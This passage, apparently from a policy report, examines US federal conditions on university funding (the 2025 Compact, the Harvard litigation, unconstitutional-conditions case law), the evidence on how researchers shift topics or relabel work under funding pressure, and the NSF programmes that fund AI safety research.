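| Arizona | Did not agree to the terms | It sent its own statement of principles and wanted to keep talking |
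| Vanderbilt | Sent comments | It said nobody had asked it to accept or reject the draft |
| Texas | No public decision | Its board's chair had called the invitation an honour |

MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that the university already met or exceeded many of the Compact's standards. She objected mainly to its premise, so softer terms would not have resolved her objection. Brown's president, Christina Paxson, objected partly because the Compact would alter the settlement Brown had signed in July. The University of Virginia declined the Compact but still negotiated with the administration, and made its own settlement five days later.

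Valley Forge Military College, a two-year institution in Pennsylvania, was the first to accept the Compact, Steptoe reported in November 2025. New College of Florida, a small public college that Governor Ron DeSantis's administration had overhauled, followed. Grand Canyon University in Arizona said its policies already matched the terms but that it would wait for an official invitation. Neither of the two that accepted is a major research institution, so they had few federal research grants to gain or lose, and signing was much less risky for them than it would be for a university with hundreds of laboratories.

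California's governor, Gavin Newsom, threatened to withdraw state funding from any university that signed the Compact, and Democrats in Virginia made a similar threat. The University of Southern California could therefore have lost state money for its students if it accepted, or federal favour if it declined. Newsom was also using public money as leverage over universities' choices, although he wanted them to stay independent of Washington.

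### From signatures to public statements

On 3 August 2026 McMahon tried again, with a "call to action" letter to the leaders of every American college. She asked each institution to publish a statement by the end of the year on how it would deal with seven subjects, including admissions, free speech, cost, academic standards and foreign influence. This time she did not ask anyone to sign anything. The law firm Nixon Peabody's note *Education Department asks colleges to publicly detail reform commitments* (2026) describes the letter as a recalibration of the strategy behind the Compact.

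The letter covered research in more detail than the Compact had. McMahon wrote that universities should be "orienting the research enterprise to support the country's economic and security needs" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Compact 2.0 and the McMahon statement*). She also asked how they would keep "malign foreign actors" away from sensitive research. An alignment group could easily describe its work as serving national security, but it would need to answer the question about foreign actors more carefully if it shares its methods with Chinese researchers.

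The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the heads of four universities, including Johns Hopkins and Arizona State, helped develop the letter, according to a Bloomberg report that Alexander cites. Jenna Storey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how she helped bring the AAU's leaders into the talks in *Thoughts on Secretary McMahon's New Letter to Universities* (2026). The AAU was campaigning against the proposed grant rule that same summer, so it presumably saw the letter as a more acceptable form of accountability.

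Other groups disagreed about what the letter meant. Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education (ACE), the main association of American colleges, called it "a tentative handshake" (ACE, *Department of Education Issues National Call to Action for Campuses*, 2026). PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, saw it as "another blatant attempt" to pressure universities. The Association of Governing Boards replied that it shared many of the goals but that each university's own board should decide how to reach them.

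No count of the statements seems to be public yet, and colleges have until 31 December to publish them. *McMahon Says ‘Institutional Decay’ Compelled a ‘Reckoning’* (Blake, 2026) reports that McMahon called Vanderbilt "a model of courage and clarity" in a speech there in October. She also commended Yale and Washington University for reports acknowledging that universities had helped erode public trust.

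In Florida, private colleges may soon have to comply with the request. On 20 November 2026 the state commission that licenses them advanced a draft rule requiring them to submit such a statement or risk their licence (Moody, 2026, *Florida Aims to Compel ‘Call to Action’ Response*). The commission will consider the rule again in January, and the state Board of Education would have to approve it. The head of an association of Florida colleges called the proposal "outrageous", partly because public universities face no such demand, and said the questions made little sense for schools that teach welding or cosmetology. Losing a licence would be worse for a college than losing federal grants, so a state could turn a fairly mild federal letter into a stricter condition than the Compact.

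### What the government may ask for in return for money

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine, a rule of American law, limits all such bargains. The government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it has no duty to provide the benefit. The rule is hard to apply because every grant comes with conditions, and many of them affect what the recipient says. Three Supreme Court decisions show roughly which conditions the Court allows.

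In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, rules that barred staff in federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government may choose to pay for one activity and not another, and the clinics remained free to discuss abortion in separate projects with other money. On the same reasoning, an agency can fund tests of AI systems and refuse to let the grant pay for lobbying about AI laws. But Chief Justice Rehnquist added that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, where the Constitution restricts the government's use of funding to control speech.

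The leading case on a whole-university condition is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which concerned the Solomon Amendment of 1994. The amendment went much further than the 1970 ban on defence research grants to colleges that excluded recruiters. As it stood in 2006, if any part of a university gave military recruiters less access than other employers, the whole university could lose money from the Defense Department and several other agencies. Many law schools wanted to keep military recruiters away because the military excluded openly gay people, but if a law school did so, its university's physics department could lose its grants.

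The Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned that Congress could have used its power to raise armies to order universities to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The law regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. This is the best precedent for defenders of university-wide conditions, because the Court saw no constitutional problem in putting unrelated research money at risk.

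The Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with prostitutes and did not want to take a position. The Court struck the requirement down by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may define the programme it is paying for but may not use the money to control speech outside it. A group that has had to declare the government's view as its own cannot then express a different one outside the programme, as the clinics in *Rust* could.

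Under these cases, only part of the Compact looks lawful. The law already restricts racial preferences in admissions, and a tuition freeze does not regulate opinions. But a promise to abolish departments for their hostility to conservative ideas is much closer to the pledge the Court rejected in 2013. The government could answer that it was offering a preference and leaving ordinary grants open to all, but a preference worth hundreds of millions of dollars is still a benefit. The government would also have to show what authority it had to set these conditions. Congress wrote the conditions in the Solomon Amendment and the AIDS law, whereas the Compact came from the executive branch alone.

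No court has had to decide whether the Compact was constitutional, because no major university signed it. State universities such as Virginia and Arizona might have struggled to challenge it in court, since courts haven't settled whether public bodies have First Amendment rights against the federal government. Their professors do have those rights, and it was researchers who sued over the cancelled grants at UC.

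### Harvard in court

Harvard's case is the fullest test so far. On 31 March 2025 a federal task force on antisemitism told Harvard it was reviewing more than $8.7 billion of the university's federal funding. In letters on 3 and 11 April, the government said that to keep the funding, Harvard had to close its diversity programmes, reduce the power of students and untenured faculty, and pay for an outside audit to ensure that every department was "individually viewpoint diverse". Departments that failed would have to hire "a critical mass of new faculty" to correct the balance. A separate list included a claim on all of Harvard's assets as security for good behaviour. The government would be the final judge of compliance until at least the end of 2028.

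Such an audit would have covered the computer science department as well as the law school. AI safety researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether governments should slow it down, and an official would have had a say in whether a department held the right mix of these opinions.

Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the task force froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. The announcement cited "Harvard's statement today", which later made it hard to argue that the freeze was unrelated to the refusal. The NIH alone paused 658 grants.

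On 3 September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs, in Boston, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Harvard, had ignored the procedures in Title VI, and had made the cuts arbitrarily. She wrote that officials had used antisemitism "as a smokescreen" for an ideological attack on leading universities (quoted in Nonprofit Issues, *MA Court holds actions against Harvard are illegal*). She also wrote that Harvard "was wrong to tolerate hateful behavior for as long as it did" (The Washington Times, 2025), but she found little connection between that behaviour and the research that lost funding (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*).

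The court's *Judgment* (2025), issued in October, restored the funding and permanently barred officials from freezing, ending or refusing Harvard's grants in retaliation for its speech. It also barred them from doing so over alleged discrimination unless they follow Title VI. The government can still cut funds within that law's limits after holding a hearing and making a finding. Other universities can cite the ruling, but the order protects only Harvard.

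The government appealed in December 2025, and three judges of the First Circuit appeals court heard the case on 5 October 2026. *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reports that the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, hardly mentioned antisemitism. He argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that a dispute over cancelled grants is a contract claim, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. He said the terms of the grants would let the government end funding for a reason as mundane as lead paint.

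Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation and was not asking for a refund. The judges seemed to side with him. Judge Sandra Lynch said that there had been no investigation or findings, and that the administration apparently "didn't want to have to cope" with the law and facts of the case. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

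Which court hears the case matters because a contract claim might get Harvard the money promised in existing grants, but it would be of little use against an agency that quietly stopped making new ones, since an applicant without a grant has no contract to enforce.

### Accountability and merit

In *A Higher Education Compact that Protects American Students, Parents and Taxpayers*, Shires (2026) argues for the Compact on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. He begins with the public's investment in universities, which includes nearly $60 billion a year in federal research grants as well as student aid and tax breaks. Gallup found that the share of Americans with confidence in higher education fell from 57 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent in 2024, then rose to 42 per cent in 2025. Shires thinks universities took the money for 80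 years without accepting much responsibility for what the public got in return.

His best argument is that the Compact was more open than what came before. Earlier administrations put what they wanted from universities in guidance letters and grant instructions that few voters would ever read, he writes, while the Compact set it out in one document that anyone could criticise. Universities could also save time, because an agency that had checked a signatory's civil rights record once would not need to check it again for every grant. ACE itself had organised a joint call with more than 50 other organisations in May 2025 to renew the "historic compact" between universities and the government.

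Published conditions are better than secret ones. UC researchers learned how agencies had searched their grants only because they sued. But publishing a condition does not help a university much if it is too vague to show how officials will apply it. Shires also describes the Compact as voluntary, with no penalty so far for refusing, but writes that the government will hold universities "to the standards stated in the draft Compact" whether they sign or not. If so, refusing to sign would have made little difference.

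The two sides disagree about whether the draft protected academic freedom. Binkley and Mattise reported that it lacked the protection that the Columbia and Brown agreements include, while Shires points to language requiring universities to respect academic freedom. Both could be right, because a university's duty to respect its professors' freedom does not stop the government from interfering with the university.

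Mitchell called the offer "a Faustian bargain" that would set "a horrible precedent", in interviews collected in ACE's *White House Calls for Institutions to Sign Compact With Federal Government* (2025). More than 30 higher education organisations joined ACE in asking the White House to withdraw it, arguing that it would give the government unprecedented control over academic life. ACE's chief lobbyist, Jon Fansmith, objected that freezing tuition and limiting international students might cost some colleges more than they gained in grants. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, agreed that elite universities needed reform but compared the Compact to fixing a watch with a hammer.

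For research, the argument from merit is the most important. A reviewer comparing two alignment proposals learns nothing about either from the universities' tuition fees. Universities overstate the argument a little when they imply that merit has ever been the only criterion, since Congress reserves some research money for states that usually get less of it, and the Defense Department funds what is useful to the military. But those criteria at least concern the research or where it takes place, whereas under the Compact the better proposal could lose because of how its university ran admissions.

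The associations' members want federal money with as few obligations as possible, which is a reason to doubt the associations' claim that universities are already reforming. It does not weaken the merit argument, which a taxpayer with no connection to a university could also make.

### How a condition could reach an AI safety group

The government can affect AI safety research most directly by freezing all of a university's government funding. In July 2025 the NSF suspended 280 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worth $179 million, about $90 million of it unspent. Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, found that 65 of the grants were in computer and information science. Six came from the Robust Intelligence programme, which funds many kinds of AI research, including some on safety. In August a judge ordered the NSF to restore the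 grants.

Shan also found that 83 of the suspended grants were for projects shared with other institutions, so a group could lose its partner even if its own university had no dispute with the government. Another 38 were awards for early-career faculty, who are least likely to have other funding. An assistant professor who loses a year of research before a tenure decision may not be able to make up the time after a court restores the grant.

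The NSF ended nearly 200 grants at Harvard in May 2025, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. The NSF's programme for research on safe AI had funded a Harvard project on the theory of generative AI safety, but it is unclear whether that award was among those cancelled. If it was, it would be a clear case of AI safety research losing federal money because of a dispute about the university. The same programme also funded work at Pennsylvania on mathematical safety guarantees in systems that learn by trial and error.

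Delays are harder to detect, because a researcher waiting for a decision cannot easily tell a political hold from a slow office. *NSF Lifts Grant Hold on Harvard After Media Inquiries* (Sella, Arsenault and colleagues, New York Times) reported that the NSF held back some grants to Harvard and other universities and released them after reporters asked about the hold. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley over foreign funding that it said the university had not properly disclosed. The researchers said they had received no foreign funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the grants covered a wide range of subjects, that two of them had already been cancelled once and restored by a court, and that such suspensions do not appear in public grant records.

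A freeze does not necessarily stop all new work. Cornell was on the NIH's list in April 2025 and did not settle until November, yet on 1 September it began a project on controlling generative models with $594,753 from the NSF. According to the abstract, in NSF's *RI*, the project will "advance the field of artificial intelligence safety". Agencies did not all treat a given university the same way, and a computer scientist applying to the NSF was apparently in a better position than a biologist who depended on the NIH.

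Foundation money partly protects some groups from a federal freeze, which doesn't apply to private gifts. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended $1 million over two years for interpretability and safety research at Harvard led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. But the group still uses the university's buildings, computers and administrators, and it may have to compete with every other laboratory for emergency help. Under the Compact's enforcement clause, a violation could also have let private donors ask for their money back, though a foundation that valued the work would have no reason to do so.

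Restricting international students could do as much damage as cutting funding. In May 2025 the government tried to stop Harvard from enrolling them, but a court blocked it. AI laboratories rely heavily on doctoral students from abroad, and a safety group that lost half its students could not replace them with a grant. The Compact's 15 per cent limit on international students would have applied only to undergraduates, so its direct effect on research groups would have been smaller.

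Institutional neutrality could affect what safety researchers say in public. They often advise governments on AI laws, and some sign open letters calling for a slowdown. Under the Compact they could have done this as individuals, but a university centre that recommended regulation under its own name might have broken the terms. With a year's federal funding at stake, a cautious university lawyer would probably tell the centre to publish its test results without the recommendation. This is a prediction, because no major university signed.

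No AI safety group has been confirmed to have lost its funding under a condition on its whole university. The closest documented example is the freeze on the six UCLA grants, which shows that such a freeze can affect general AI research. Confirming a loss to safety research would require matching the suspended awards to their abstracts, including awards missing from the public records.

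## How far researchers change direction for money

Researchers can respond to a funding condition by changing topic, relabelling their work, looking for another funder, quietly dropping one line of research while keeping the others, or leaving academic research. Outsiders would notice only some of these responses, and could mistake a relabelled project for a new topic when the research itself hasn't changed.

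### When switching pays

A simple rule gives a first guess at which response a researcher will choose. Researchers move to a new topic when the gain in expected funding is greater than the cost of switching. Expected funding is the size of a grant, G, multiplied by the chance of winning it, p, so a researcher moves when

p(new) × G(new) − p(old) × G(old) > C

where C is the cost of switching. That cost includes equipment, months of learning and the papers the researcher would otherwise have written, as well as whatever it is worth to them to stay with a question they care about.

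Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher has had a 20 per cent chance of winning a $500,000 grant. The agency then turns against the topic, and the chance falls to 4 per cent. With invented figures, the options might look like this:

| Response | Chance × grant | Expected funding | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | 4% × $500,000 | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Relabel | 16% × $500,000 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 |
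| Apply to a foundation | 15% × $300,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Change topic | 20% × $500,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |

Relabelling is easily the best option because it takes only a few days' writing. If officials read proposals closely enough to notice that only the wording has changed, its chance of success drops back to 4 per cent and the foundation becomes the best option. The agency could still pay for a change of topic, but it would have to offer more than $925,000 for the new one.

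The table covers a single grant. A researcher who expects to apply three times on the new topic pays the switching cost only once and comes out $150,000 ahead, compared with $105,000 from three applications to the foundation. Younger researchers have more grants ahead of them, so they should be more willing to switch. But this assumes that the agency will still fund the new topic in ten years. If its priorities change with every administration, researchers have less reason to follow them, which makes it harder for officials to steer science by ending grants.

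Quietly dropping a topic is easiest for researchers with several projects, who can write the next proposal about a different one. Leaving is more appealing when other employers pay more, and in AI they pay unusually well.

### The price of a new topic

The NIH funds scientists' own ideas, but it also sets aside money for topics it has chosen and publishes calls for work on them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. His data covered 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. He used the text of scientists' earlier papers to measure how close each call was to their past work, then looked at who applied. The scientists in his model follow much the same rule as above, except that they also consider how many rivals will apply.

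Myers found that scientists were very reluctant to change direction. According to the abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the NIH would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change. His online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closely related next project. A project on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about as different as scientists' next projects usually are, and the virologist would need the fourfold increase to prefer it to the dengue project.

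Closeness to past work also affected who applied far more than the size of the budget did. Being in the top 1 per cent for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

This suggests that money for a topic mostly attracts researchers who were already close to it and leads few others to change direction. That isn't necessarily a waste, because Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. Defenders of topic priorities can fairly cite this as evidence that a government can direct some of its research money without getting worse science.

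The estimate may be too high for some other cases. NIH staff told Myers that they often used the calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may have been ones that scientists already found unattractive. Attracting them to a popular topic might take less money. Myers also studied offers of extra funding, whereas a researcher whose current topic is about to lose its funding has less to give up by moving.

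Of the four parts of research independence, Myers measures the choice of question. His findings about it are fairly reassuring, but they probably overstate how firmly AI researchers would hold to their topics. A biomedical laboratory may own instruments that cost more than $100,000 each and suit only some kinds of work, while a group that trains neural networks can use the same computers to study image recognition or deceptive chatbots. A modest call for proposals might therefore draw people into AI safety from neighbouring subjects, or draw safety researchers away. Moving into experimental work would still be expensive for a theorist who has never run large experiments, because it would require computing power as well as new skills.

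### Finding another funder

In August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists who wanted to create or study newer lines had to find private, state or local money. If they also had federal grants, they had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. The condition restricted methods more than questions, because researchers could study any question they liked with the approved cells. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, so those lines were of little use for developing treatments.

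Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by comparing how often American and foreign authors cited 16 founding papers in the field before and after the policy. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, another field of biology that took off in the United States in 1998 but faced no such restriction. On this measure, American stem-cell research in 2002 and 2003 was 59 per cent lower relative to foreign research than it would otherwise have been. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 per cent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

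The recovery depended on whether researchers could raise money elsewhere. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions made up only part of the loss. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Some researchers worked with partners in countries with looser rules, and the number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001. Several states also promised money, but New Jersey was the first to pay out research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

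The estimate may overstate the condition's effect. American output was already down by 51 per cent in 2001, and scientists must have started much of the work published that year before Bush announced the policy. Furman and colleagues attribute this early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also increasing their commitment to stem cell research, which would have lowered the American share even if no American had stopped work. The comparison with RNA interference can't correct for that, because it removes only trends the two fields shared.

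A similar limit on AI safety research would probably produce a similar division. Private donors are keen on the subject, and the field is small enough for them to replace a good deal of federal money, as they did for stem cells. The best-known groups would presumably get most of the donors' money. However, foundations can't afford to take over every project. Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) surveyed NIH-funded researchers whose grants came under political attack in 2003, and a quarter of the respondents said the attack had made them more likely to look for money outside the NIH. Yet all but eight of the 82 had already sent the NIH another proposal, and those she interviewed explained that only federal grants could pay for projects on the scale they wanted. Academics who need a large computing cluster may depend on federal grants for much the same reason.

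Firearm research in the United States had fewer alternative funders. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, funded studies that found a higher risk of homicide in homes with guns. Gun-rights groups objected. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment to the agency's budget, which barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before, from the injury budget to brain injuries.

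The amendment did not forbid research, but nobody could say which findings about the dangers of guns would count as promoting gun control, and CDC officials avoided the subject almost entirely for two decades. In 2018 Congress stated that the agency could study the causes of gun violence, and for fiscal 2020 it gave the CDC and the NIH a total of $25 million for such research. Since funding resumed with the amendment still in force, the wording alone cannot have stopped it. Officials had presumably read the lost $2.6 million as a warning and waited for Congress to withdraw that warning.

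The firearm case is weaker evidence than the stem-cell study because the clause and the budget cut came together, so their effects can't be separated. It is still the best of these cases for judging whether researchers stay funded after an unwelcome result. A comparable clause for AI might bar researchers from using grants to promote restrictions on AI development. A university could still test whether a model helps people make weapons, but an official might hesitate to fund the test if a bad result would strengthen the case for a new law.

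### Old research in new words

The 2003 attack on the NIH mostly targeted studies of sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. An amendment in the House of Representatives to cancel five grants failed by two votes. A congressional staff member then sent the NIH, apparently by mistake, a list of more than 250 other grants that a conservative lobbying group said it had compiled. The NIH reviewed and defended them all, and no researcher lost any money. Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and sent her survey to all 162.

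Of the 82 researchers who replied, 51 per cent said they now removed risky words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH proposals. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. The researchers said NIH project officers often recommended such changes. Most thought the new words made no difference to the science, but others said they made the newest research harder to find in the NIH's database.

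In 2025 the NIH made this advice a requirement. In March it told staff to check awards before releasing the next payment, and to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from any that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 awards that continued from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries that had contained a term from the NIH's later screening list, 39.7 per cent had lost every such term a year later. The year before, 4 of 5,242 had. Phrases like "a minority of cells" nearly always survived, so the editors were reading for meaning.

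It is harder to tell whether the research changed too. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. They found only new wording in 20, but in 49 the edit had changed a stated aim or another part of the study that concerned the group. Records of clinical trials changed much less. Projects that dropped a group's name from the summary registered new trials naming that group at about the same rate as projects with unchanged summaries (6.4 and 6.2 per cent). Few projects run trials, though, and Xie and colleagues accept that the edited summaries cannot show whether the research itself changed.

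The edits to project summaries distorted the government's figures. NIH uses software to calculate its spending on minority health from these summaries. Among projects in that category that were still receiving money, 99.4 per cent stayed in it if their summary was unchanged, but only 15.7 per cent did if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

Relabelling a project works much less well when a funder objects to its subject than when it objects only to certain words. The NIH terminated 46.7 per cent of awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8 per cent of all awards, although it may since have reinstated most of those it terminated. The gap remained large after Xie and colleagues allowed for how many listed words each award contained.

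Xie and colleagues' study is relevant to two parts of independence, choosing a research question and staying funded. It can't show that rewording saved anyone's grant, because it followed the wording only of awards that continued. Officials had also asked for the changes. The Stanford academics whom Glantz and Albers studied had less to do, because Pentagon staff wrote the military justifications for them.

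AI safety researchers could relabel their work more easily than most other researchers. A group that checks whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others can accurately describe this as fairness, reliability or robustness research. The same group could call its work security research for a defence agency and alignment research for a foundation. This gives researchers some protection, but it makes keyword counts of safety research, including Roytburg and Miller's, less reliable. If the number of NSF abstracts that mention fairness fell by half, that would not necessarily mean half the research had stopped.

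### Topics dropped in silence

Of Kempner's respondents, 24 per cent went further than changing words. Seventeen per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 per cent had redesigned their work to look safer. One researcher stopped studying single people and sexual minorities and studied the sexual health of married heterosexual couples instead. The topics researchers avoided included abortion, condom use and childhood sexual abuse.

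None of the researchers had lost their grants, so they were responding to a threat rather than a loss of money. The rule can account for this if they thought they had become less likely to win their next grant. But only a third thought the controversy had made the NIH less likely to fund them personally, perhaps because they had already adjusted their proposals.

Kempner acknowledges limits to what her survey can prove. It had no comparison group, respondents were recalling events from years earlier, and three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena. The most frightened researchers may well have stayed out of the survey. She also surveyed only people who had already won NIH grants, which leaves out the graduate students who watched the controversy and chose another subject.

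The reaction to the 2025 word lists gives better evidence, because it includes people whose own grants were not at risk. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists usually post papers before journals review them, so the dates are close to when they wrote them. They compared universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less. After the lists became public in early 2025, the share of papers whose abstracts used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. This is a large change, because only about one paper in nine in the whole sample used such a word.

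Some of the decline seems to be a change of subject. About half of it came from papers whose main question was gender, race or the environment. An economist would have found it difficult, though possible in theory, to write the same paper without any flagged word, because the list included "women" and "gender". Before 2025, 85 per cent of papers on gender or race used a flagged word in that sense.

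Direct loss of grants is unlikely to be the main cause. Fewer than a fifth of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, and excluding those papers made little difference to the result. The economists seem to have responded to pressure on their universities, or to a general sense that these subjects had become dangerous. If so, a condition on a whole university may influence which questions researchers choose even when none of its terms concern research.

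The finding isn't secure. The main estimate only just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and a simpler comparison just meets it. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university instead of by their team of co-authors, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. The study found a difference between universities, but economists as a whole didn't abandon these topics. The number of papers on them rose in both 2024 and 2025.

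Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, based on a survey from autumn 2025, reports that 20 per cent of 4,003 American academics had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. In the 21 states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts" or similar rules, the figure was 29 per cent. These laws mainly restrict teaching, so academics seem to have applied them more broadly than they were written. The survey went to more than 225,000 addresses, and the response rate was only 3 per cent. Many of those who replied were presumably angrier than those who didn't, so 20 per cent is probably too high for academics in general.

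The differences between fields are more useful, because low response is a problem for all of them. Computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists to report avoiding a topic, though the margin of error was wide. Mathematicians were much less likely to do so. Within AI safety, this would suggest that people who prove theorems about learning systems feel less pressure than people who study what chatbots tell voters. A funder might be able to discourage the second kind of work without cancelling any of it.

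### Leaving

None of Kempner's 82 respondents had lost money, but four of them, about 5 per cent, changed their careers because of the controversy. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one gave up academic research.

Many more were considering leaving in 2025. In the survey by Ithaka S+R, 11 per cent of academics said that restrictions on research had led them to look for an academic post in another state or country, or for work outside universities. Four per cent had sought a job abroad that year, and 8 per cent had had a federal grant cancelled. Many of the people who apply for jobs in a bad year will not have moved two years later. The best evidence that researchers do leave is still the study by Gross and colleagues of the fall in defence funding in the 1970s.

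AI researchers can leave universities more easily than almost anyone in these studies, because companies are eager to hire them. A grant condition that would only irritate a biologist might therefore make an AI safety researcher resign. The researcher may keep studying the same problem, but the new employer would decide what to publish. A government that made university grants more troublesome could end up with as much safety research as before but fewer published results.

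### Longer grants and room to fail

Funders can also change what scientists study without naming a topic. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, chooses people instead of projects. At the time, it appointed them for five years, tolerated early failure, usually renewed them at least once and let them change plans. NIH grants were shorter, had aims fixed in advance, and were hard to renew if those aims had failed.

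The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with winners of prizes for young researchers who had similar records up to then. It estimated that the institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect of people taking risks. Their subjects changed too, in ways that suggested new ideas. Myers found that the NIH had to pay a great deal to move scientists towards a topic it had picked, but these scientists moved on their own once failure did them less harm.

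It is hard to know how much of this difference the funding terms caused. The institute looks for people who are about to do important work, and statistical matching on past papers may miss what its judges saw. It also gave its scientists generous budgets, so money may explain part of the difference. The institute granted three kinds of independence together (choice of questions, choice of methods and continued funding after a disappointing result), so the comparison by Azoulay and colleagues cannot show which of these matters most.

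For AI safety researchers, the freedom to change plans is probably worth more than a long award alone. Several generations of models can appear in five years, and a researcher tied to aims written in the first year could spend the last three studying a system that nobody uses. Computing needs are just as hard to predict, so a budget that looked generous at the start could be too small by the third year. An agency that can't match company salaries could offer a researcher five years without a fixed plan, which few companies would. The offer would be much less attractive if the agency could end the award whenever its priorities changed.

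## How the United States funds alignment research in universities

The US government has opened two programmes since 2023 that pay universities specifically for research on making AI systems safe and reliable. The NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in which researchers proposed their own questions and could have up to four years to answer them. AI Forge began in June 2026 under DARPA, the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It gives researchers a list of questions and 12 months to answer them. Both programmes cover a good deal of alignment research, although neither title mentions it.

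### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme over fiscal 2023 and 2024, making about nine awards a year. Of this, $5 million was private money, from a grant recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If the NSF paid the rest, its share was about $7.5 million a year. That is roughly 1 per cent of what the agency now invests in AI, which its web page *Super Intelligence* puts at more than $700 million a year.

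In its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the National Science Foundation asked for principles and methods that would apply beyond one product. A learning-enabled system is any system with a part that learns from data, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. The call listed obvious failures, such as crashes, and "silent failures" that people may not notice at the time. For example, a model might report high confidence about data unlike anything it trained on, or a system might be "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the central worry of alignment research. Interpretability projects could also qualify if looking inside a model might reveal behaviour that outside tests would miss.

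The NSF refused to fund projects that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. Applicants had to show a separate safety benefit. This rule was useful because researchers can present almost any improvement in AI as safety research. For instance, a self-driving car that recognises more pedestrians will hit fewer of them. The NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, presumably because it funds computer security elsewhere.

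The NSF required each proposal to have four labelled sections, covering the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan, and validation. It returned any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and propose and test a technique for measuring how safe it was. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system.

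These requirements probably suited robotics engineers better than people who study language models, because engineers can define a collision more precisely than anyone has defined an honest answer. Applications were also due in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most groups probably had little chatbot research to build on.

The first awards fit this pattern. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, eight of which were about robots, vehicles, power grids or other automated control. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that would monitor a robot's actions and step in when they became unsafe. University of Virginia researchers planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software. A Wisconsin-Madison project aimed to detect data that differ from what a model has seen before.

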